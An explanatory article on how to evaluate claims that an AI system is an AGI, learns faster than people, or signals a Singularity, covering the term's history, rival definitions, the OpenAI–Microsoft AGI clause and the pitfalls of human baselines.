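# How to judge claims of human-level AI, faster-than-human learning and the Singularity

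## Three claims and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the range of tasks people can do, though researchers disagree about the exact test. For years only a small group of academics used the term, but by 2026 company heads were using it in product announcements. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk had already said that the Singularity had arrived.

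Talk of this kind tends to run three claims together:

1. Some existing system is an AGI.
2. That system learns and reasons faster than people do.
3. A Singularity will follow, or has already begun.

"Singularity" roughly means a point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast to predict, though several distinct claims share the name. Accepting the first claim does not commit someone to the second or third, and different evidence bears on each.

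### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the military balance between states. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. His definition did not require the AI to be conscious.

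The ideas behind all three claims already appear in that paper, a few paragraphs apart. Gubrud did not say that any such system existed, only that people might build one in the first few decades of the 21st century. After the definition, he argued that electronic components pass signals a million times faster than neurons, and that a factory can copy a finished machine without putting each copy through a 20-year education. He then discussed the "technological singularity", an idea he took from Vernor Vinge and treated as a possibility ("if" one lies ahead).

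Few scientists noticed Gubrud's paper, according to Al Jazeera's *لماذا ارتبط مفهوم الذكاء الاصطناعي العام بالأسلحة منذ ولادته؟* (2025), which retells interviews from the magazine *Wired*. A second group later arrived at the same words independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would offend colleagues. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether programs have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later and acknowledges that it used the term earlier.

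The word "general" distinguished AGI from work on specific problems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Mitchell on this, along with Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and heard the term as a slight on everyone with narrower aims. Pei Wang, an early member of the AGI group, gives much the same account as Mitchell. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, says that for many of these researchers AGI was the original goal of AI, with a "G" added to separate it from problem-specific work. In a 2007 text, Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI need not solve every problem but needs the potential to solve any problem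 "given proper experience". This describes breadth and the ability to learn without setting a level of performance.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Ordinary use has since blurred the distinction between breadth and level. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, were general but weak, because people could ask them about almost anything but they could barely write a coherent page.

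Narrow AI handles one task or family of tasks, at any level of skill. AGI must handle a broad range of tasks at some human level, but definitions differ on which level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes a weak sense, in which a general-purpose system performs about as well as an average person, from a full sense, in which it does roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or above, without help, and learns efficiently. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI if they use different senses of the term.

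A superintelligence is an AI system well beyond both, far better than the best people in nearly every field. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes the philosopher David Chalmers's definition, by which a superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

A US federal announcement about "Super Intelligence" is not evidence that anyone has built a superintelligence, because the government now uses the term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text. Its third section gives the new term the meaning that US law already gave to AI: any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations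 or decisions for objectives people have set. A spam filter would qualify. Agencies have used the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same official web pages in December. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies", a remark that Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) repeats.

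### Why no claim entails the next

Whether an AGI also learns faster than people depends on the definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, including speed at simple mental tasks and storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks would be at least about as quick as an adult, but it would not have to be quicker, and it could have needed vastly more experience than any adult has had to reach that level. A system can also do well on some of these abilities and badly on others. GPT-5, a 2025 model, earned all 10 available points for mathematics, 3 for speed and none for memory storage. This is called a jagged profile, meaning very high ability on some tasks and very low ability on others that people find similar or easier.

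Gubrud thought the step from AGI to faster-than-human thought was short. A machine that reproduced human intelligence would never tire and would have calculators and databases wired in, so he thought that matching people would "probably" mean surpassing them. This is plausible, at least for routine work. But fast signals produce fast thinking only if the machine needs about as many steps as a brain does. If its method takes a million times as many steps, one after another, to reach the same answer, it loses the hardware's speed advantage. The argument also concerns thinking, which is different from learning.

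Many systems, such as calculators, are fast but narrow, so the second claim could be true of a system that isn't AGI. Speed alone also doesn't lead to a Singularity. A program might master unfamiliar games faster than any person and still be useless at AI research, and the usual route to a Singularity depends on AI research. That route is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

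Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a superintelligence. A machine that only matches a well-educated adult cannot design a leading AI model, because such an adult cannot design one. A defender of the explosion can reply that a company could run a hundred thousand copies of the machine day and night. That is a serious reply, but it depends on the further premise that AI research speeds up when more workers of ordinary ability join in, and keeps speeding up as the easy discoveries run out.

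Some writers define AGI so that the first one would be capable of starting an intelligence explosion. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, for example, reserves the term for systems that can compete with the best the human intellect can achieve. This is a legitimate definition, but under it, a model's success against ordinary adults doesn't show that it is an AGI. A speaker who has established AGI only in the weaker sense can't draw conclusions that depend on the stronger one.

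The third claim does not depend on the first two either. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI separately from "recursive AI", which can do AI research and development by itself, and they allow that some of the advanced systems they describe could arrive before or after AGI. The Week reports, for example, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current models but no continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning after release without losing what was learned before.

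### How the systems in question work

Most of the systems at issue are built around a large language model. The model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights number in the billions or more, and they store what the network has learned. During training, a computer program changes them.

The first stage of training uses text cut into tokens, which are units a little shorter than a word on average. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, which lowers a penalty. The standard penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The program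 repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and a program or a person scores them. Training then adjusts the weights further to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the others less likely.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people are using it. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) says that a model never edits its own weights "on the fly", and that each improvement still comes from training or engineering that people have started. A model in use can still adapt to what is in its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. For example, after seeing three invoices in an unusual format, it may handle the fourth correctly.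 This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. The model loses the skill when the invoices leave the window, unless other software has kept a note.

That other software is called the harness. It feeds the model input, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, such as running a program or opening a web page. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that the result of each action becomes part of the next input. The University of Sydney piece points out that even an agent's goal is outside the model, and the loop has to supply it again at every cycle. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together.

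Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Calling a score "human-level" also requires a human baseline, the human result to which the machine's result is compared. Baselines vary a good deal. One may come from paid volunteers seeing the task for the first time, and another from specialists with years of practice.

### Four measures of "faster"

When someone says that a machine learns faster than a person, the speaker may be counting any of four things:

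- examples, meaning how much data or experience the learner needs to reach a given skill (a learner that needs little has high sample efficiency)
- attempts, meaning how many tries or moves it needs when it has to find out for itself what works (on an unfamiliar task, needing few actions compared with people is called action efficiency)
- clock time, from start to finish
- cost, in money or in energy

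Measuring learning speed by time can give a different ranking from measuring it by the number of examples needed. In an invented case, a seed bank wants to tell two varieties of wheat apart by the look of the grain. A new assistant studies 30 labelled grains for an hour and then sorts fresh grains with 95% accuracy. An image-recognition program reaches the same accuracy after training for ten minutes on 60,000 labelled photographs. The program learned in one-sixth of the time, but the assistant needed only one two-thousandth as many examples.

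Even the result on time depends on when timing starts. If the photographs do not exist yet and each takes five seconds to make, the seed bank needs more than 80 hours of photography before the ten minutes can begin. Comparing energy use can also give a different result from comparing cost. Ten minutes of computing may use more energy than the assistant's brain does in an hour and still cost far less than the assistant's wage.

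Real systems can also be faster than people by one measure but not by another. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in a test made of unfamiliar games, so it did better when measured by attempts. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet first, which is a criticism of the number of examples used. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, by which he means in less clock time.

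It also matters what the learner is being compared with. In an interview earlier in 2026, Brockman said that a better starting model makes "learning from its own mistakes" faster. The context in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* makes clear that he was comparing new models with older ones. His remark could be true even though a person might learn the same thing from fewer mistakes.

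## Choosing a definition of artificial general intelligence

The claim that an existing system is an AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker defines AGI. The definitions in use fall into four families. Some compare a system with people on the tasks people do, some measure the economic value of its work, some measure how well it learns, and some use a scale instead of a single threshold. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that better evidence about AI systems will not necessarily make the definitions converge, because the definitions measure different things.

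### Matching people on tasks

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with an imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does better the more often interrogators guess wrong. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes.

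In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator can raise any subject, so the game tests breadth without a list of subjects. But the result depends on the judges as well as the machine. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects that the game leaves the measuring to people who have no clear definition or procedure. He thinks Turing meant it mainly as a device in a philosophical argument. Machines can now win the game. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in 2025, interrogators took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time. Success in a five-minute conversation is weak evidence about whether the same model could keep a firm's books for a month.

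In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed testing machines on work instead of conversation. Under the employment test in his paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a machine has human-level intelligence when it can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Until then, the fraction of those jobs it can do acceptably measures its progress. Nilsson wanted engineers to build one educable system that could learn any of these jobs, as a new employee does, rather than a separate machine for each.

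Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject this definition, among others, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Hassabis's definition excludes physical work such as plumbing but includes unpaid mental work such as learning a card game or planning a funeral. The ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is a more precise version of the same idea.

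Definitions of this kind are close to what most people mean by AGI, and anyone can challenge a claim by finding an ordinary task that the system can't do. But Aguilera Briones points out that phrases like "human level" leave open which people, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, chooses roughly the median person and most cognitive tasks. Suppose one of the tasks is to translate a Finnish contract into Japanese. The median adult can't do it, so even a bad machine translation beats the human baseline, though a professional translator would do better than the machine. Across thousands of tasks, comparing the system with specialists instead of the median adult can change whether it counts as AGI.

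### Counting economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, and point to its emphasis on measurable performance. Paid work is a sensible criterion because somebody needs the tasks done, and employers usually notice when they are done badly. A high examination score doesn't show that the tasks are needed or that anyone would notice bad work.

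The weak points in the definition are the words "most" and "valuable". Sarma and colleagues note that the charter doesn't say which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". The value of a task also changes as machines improve. Firms once paid many clerks to do arithmetic, but machines took over that work so completely that it now makes up almost none of the wage bill. A machine therefore gets almost no credit for doing it. Other work that machines take over could lose its value in the same way, unless the definition uses a list of jobs fixed at a particular date.

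Surveys of AI researchers use a related term, high-level machine intelligence, but define it in different ways. In one version, machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another sets a much higher bar, requiring that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues use both meanings in different places in their report, which language models drafted and people then checked.

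Such details can change an expert's answer by decades. In a 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116, although a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the difference to deployment, which they think full automation requires and high-level machine intelligence does not. The 69-year gap is a reason not to compare forecasts that use different terms. The dates themselves are too old to be a guide to the present, since the medians had been 2060 and 2164 only a year earlier.

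Economic evidence can also arrive late. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a laboratory could have a system capable of most paid work well before its effects appeared in employment figures. A speaker using an economic definition should say whether the system could do the work or is already doing it.

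### The AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but only to what OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so it could have cut off Microsoft, the company's largest investor, from OpenAI's best models.

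In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to audit than the charter's wording, but it measures commercial success rather than ability. A narrow program that traded shares very well could pass, while a system that matched people at everything could fail because competitors had driven the price of its work down to cost.

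OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their agreement in October 2025. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again so that the revenue payments would run until 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

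Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it, who can change it and who profits from the answer. The original clause does badly on these questions because one party to the contract had the power to certify. That gives outsiders a reason to want another judge, as they would if a manufacturer wrote its own safety standard, even if the charter's definition is right.

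### Measuring the ability to learn

Definitions based on learning give less weight to what a system can already do and more to how it copes with problems it hasn't met. The most general of them comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They reduced dozens of informal definitions to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a formula:

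Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent can be a program, a person or an animal, as long as it receives information and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment and a maze is another. The sign Σ means that the formula adds up results over every environment whose rules a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
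- V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, so it has to learn by acting.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on an agreed reference computer. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no such short program.
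- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits these four numbers but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

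Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low on the formula because it gets a high reward in only one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and does badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that learner gains a little in a huge number of simple environments.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that produces a description of μ. A computer could try every program in order of length, but some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The search therefore can't always rule out a short program that is still running, since it might yet print the right description. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition that practical tests can only approximate.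 *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes one such test.

Even a good approximation would leave other difficulties. The ranking of two agents can depend on the choice of reference computer, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the simplest problems receive a very high weight, so the score is a poor measure of performance on hard ones. For a claim about AGI, the most serious gap is that nobody knows what a person would score, and the formula doesn't define a human-level threshold. Human brains specialise in processing human senses, so Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms.

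Chollet also emphasizes learning, but returns to people as the standard. He objects to ordinary tests because developers can give a program skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, within days players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. A person who plays chess superbly must have been good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a machine whose skill came from built-in knowledge or unlimited practice.

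He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from what it starts with and what it experiences. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. Chollet measures the last three quantities against the length of the shortest program that would solve the task well enough.

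Priors are the share of that solution the system contains before training. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and didn't already have. If a fast learner understands everything after 10 examples and a slow one needs 100, the fast learner's experience stops growing after 10.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a new point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that copies the label of the nearest training point labels −0.1 correctly. If the training rule had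 also worked for every new case, the difficulty would be zero, and the task would add nothing to the score however well the system did.

Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. A conventional benchmark would give them the same score. But if one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 1.8, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1, and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25.

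This definition addresses the worry that a system did well on a test only because it had practised for it. It is no easier to compute, since it also relies on shortest programs. Chollet's practical substitute is ARC, a set of puzzles that assume only knowledge people probably have from birth, such as what an object is. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games. The formula also counts information but ignores time and energy, so a machine that took a year to learn from ten examples would score the same as one that learned the same thing in a second.

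Chollet doesn't present this as the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. By Chollet's measure, a bright eight-year-old may well be more intelligent than a system that can already run an accounts department. That is a reasonable claim about intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who needs a system to do their accounts.

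### Replacing the threshold with levels

Morris (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, written with seven co-authors including Legg, avoids a single yes or no by grading systems on two axes. One axis is performance, meaning how well the system does compared with people. The other is generality, meaning whether it does this on a narrow set of tasks or on a wide range. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the performance levels as follows:

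| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Ordinary software |
| 1, Emerging | About equal to an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, the Go program, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, while the chatbots of about 2024 were general systems at only the Emerging level. According to Aguilera Briones, Competent AGI matches most earlier ideas of AGI, so a company could truthfully call an Emerging system a kind of AGI while most listeners understood the term to mean something much more capable. Stating the level along with the term would prevent this misunderstanding.

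The scale has six levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. A general system must reach its level on most tasks. If a bare majority is enough, a system at the 99th percentile on 51% of tasks and useless on the rest could qualify as Virtuoso. It would lose that rank if it became useless on another 2% of tasks. For a system with uneven abilities, the list of tasks it can't do is more informative than its level.

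### Whether human intelligence is general

Some researchers think people are the wrong model of generality. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, only different abilities that trade off against each other. Young children, for instance, explore widely and notice things that adults miss, while adults are better at carrying out a known task.

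Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, use chess to argue that human ability is specialised. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, yet programs that are not especially hard to write beat him easily. The researchers conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. Chollet also considers human ability specialised and gives examples from psychology. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. They can pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four.

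Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Hassabis replied that their argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about brains, but this doesn't undermine Hassabis's own definition, which requires only that a system can do the tasks people can do, however small a fraction of all possible tasks those are.

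They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. That average gives equal weight to all problems, including countless ones with no pattern to learn, and Chollet points out that real-world problems are not distributed that way. The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but few people who claim to have built an AGI are claiming to have such a method.

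Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, more usefully treats AGI as a relation. In his framework, calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker names a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a scoring rule, and a budget of time, data and computing. The proof is that any system that is better at some tasks than at others can qualify if the only task counted is one it does well, but fails if the only task counted is one it does badly.

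Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn the verdict. That is too strong, because his proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the standard allows. If the standard allows failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 2%, somebody would have to shift more than 8% of the weight onto tasks it can't do for it to lose its status.

Human performance can still be a useful yardstick. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so "fit" is a meaningful word even though no human body could survive on Venus. Any measurement needs a stated range of tasks, and he argues that the tasks relevant to people are the only range anyone can currently assess meaningfully. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as the benchmark,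 but their definition still needs human results to show that a system has exceeded people, and they leave open which other tasks count as useful. But as the objection implies, matching people on human tasks does not prove that a system can solve every possible problem.

### One system under every definition

A hypothetical office system called Tern beats experienced staff at 60% of paid desk work, measured by value. It needs 1,000 examples to learn a new kind of task, while a person needs 10, and it loses what it has learned when a session ends. In this example, desk work makes up half of all paid work.

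| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Open | A five-minute chat fits into one session, and the facts given say little about conversation |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not yet | Tern cannot do most jobs, though it may earn partial credit |
| Hassabis's definition | No | It fails at 40% of desk work, and remembering yesterday is a cognitive task |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on "work" | It does 60% of desk work but only 30% of all paid work |
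| High-level machine intelligence | No, or open | It cannot do every task; whether it can do most professions depends on how its tasks are spread |
| Universal intelligence | None | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no human threshold |
| Chollet's definition | Far below a person | It needs 100 times as many examples |
| Levels of AGI | Emerging | It is strong on many tasks but weak at learning new ones |

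Whether Tern meets the charter's definition depends on which work is counted. If all paid work counts, desk work would have to make up more than 83% of it for 60% of desk work to be a majority. Tern would also have to be "highly autonomous", which is doubtful because it needs a fresh briefing every morning.

Whether Tern passes an employment test depends on how the 60% of work it can do is spread across jobs. If Tern can do every task in some jobs and none in others, it can replace many workers. If every job consists of ten equal tasks and Tern can do six of them in each, it cannot do any whole job. The 60% figure could describe both cases, so anyone who claims that an AI can do a share of "work" should specify whether they are counting tasks or jobs.

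Under Chollet's formula, needing 100 times as much experience as a person would give Tern close to one-hundredth of the person's score, if both start with equally small priors and each example still contains something Tern has not learned. Tern's forgetting may not lower its score, however. For simplicity, Chollet has the learner start afresh on each task, so forgetting would affect the score only if a single task ran over several sessions. He notes that others could extend the formula to learning over a lifetime.

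Tern is rated Emerging because Morris's Levels of AGI counts learning new skills among the abilities of a general system, and Tern is poor at it. Someone who counted only office tasks could call Tern Competent or better, because it finished 60% of them, a majority.

Aguilera Briones applied a similar test to a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under a definition based on performance. It was not supported under the psychometric and learning definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic one without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result does not settle whether the models of late 2026 are AGI. It does show that a claim can meet its author's definition of AGI but not the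 one its audience assumes.

The right definition depends on the decision to be made. An employer planning for next year needs an economic definition with a dated list of jobs. A laboratory that wants to know whether a system could take up an unfamiliar line of research needs a definition based on learning. An investor might conclude from Tern's sales that AGI had arrived in the economic sense, but those sales would be no reason to expect Tern to learn faster than the people it replaced.

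## Scoring a system across the range of human abilities

To score an AI system against people, an evaluator first has to decide which people. In an invented example, a program listens to the calls of 100 bird species and names 80 correctly. Whether it has reached human level depends on which row of this table the evaluator picks:

| Human standard | Species named | The program, with 80 |
|---|---|---|
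| Median adult | 6 | Passes |
| Well-educated adult | 10 | Passes |
| Specialist (a typical ornithologist) | 70 | Passes |
| Best living person | 97 | Fails |
| All people combined | 100 | Fails |

All people combined score 100 because somebody knows each call, though no single person knows them all. The gap between the best person and all people combined grows when a test covers many fields, since the best chemist is rarely also the best translator. A system that worked as well as a good professional in a thousand fields would have a wider range than anyone alive, but some person would still beat it in each field.

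Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult as their standard and explicitly ruled out the combined knowledge of all such adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. It would report the percentage of that sample a system outperforms, so the same results could be used to compare the system with the median adult or the top 1%.

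### How human baselines go wrong

Many evaluations involve too few people. *SPHERE* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate systems that people and AI use together, found that only five of 39 papers had more than 30 participants. Sampling error affects human baselines for machines in the same way, although those papers were not setting any. If 70% of a population can solve a task, the figure in a random sample of 30 people will usually fall between 54% and 86%. A machine that solves it 75% of the time could therefore look better or worse than people by chance. With 420 people, the range narrows to about 66% to 74%.

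A large sample can still measure the wrong thing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has a baseline from 420 online participants, who earned £15 an hour and had experience of evaluating AI. The researchers excluded four others for failing attention checks, which was sensible because careless answers lower the baseline and make the machine look better by comparison. But participants could search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, and they spent about three minutes on each question. It would be a mistake to quote the result as the score of unaided people, or of people with much more time.

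*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, has a much more demanding baseline. Its 24 paid experts had research experience directly related to their tasks, and each first spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. They had equal computing and time budgets and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Such a baseline is harder to beat when more experts try the task. On average, the best of *n* people drawn at random from a profession ranks above a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of it, which is the 67th percentile for two people and the 91st for ten. The same system could therefore beat the best of two experts but lose to the best of ten.

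Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of historical knowledge measures searching instead of memory if the system can search the web. They want human participants to have at least the same tools as the machine, along with the same instructions and answer format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, covers most of these problems. Under it, evaluators report how many people took part, how they recruited them, and the participants' qualifications, time allowed, time actually spent, available resources and incentive to try hard. A claim of "human-level" performance is hard to check without these details.

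### The ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to know a lot of facts. The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top layer is a general factor, which reflects that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. Another advantage is that nobody designed it to suit a particular AI product.

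The ten abilities in the AGI definition carry 10 points each:

| Ability | Example of a requirement | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in US Advanced Placement exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve over 95% of a set of school word problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | 0 | 7 |
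| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Invent answers to under 5% of factual questions, without searching | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Read clock faces and mentally fold shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech as accurately as a person | 0 | 6 |
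| Speed | React as quickly as an average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

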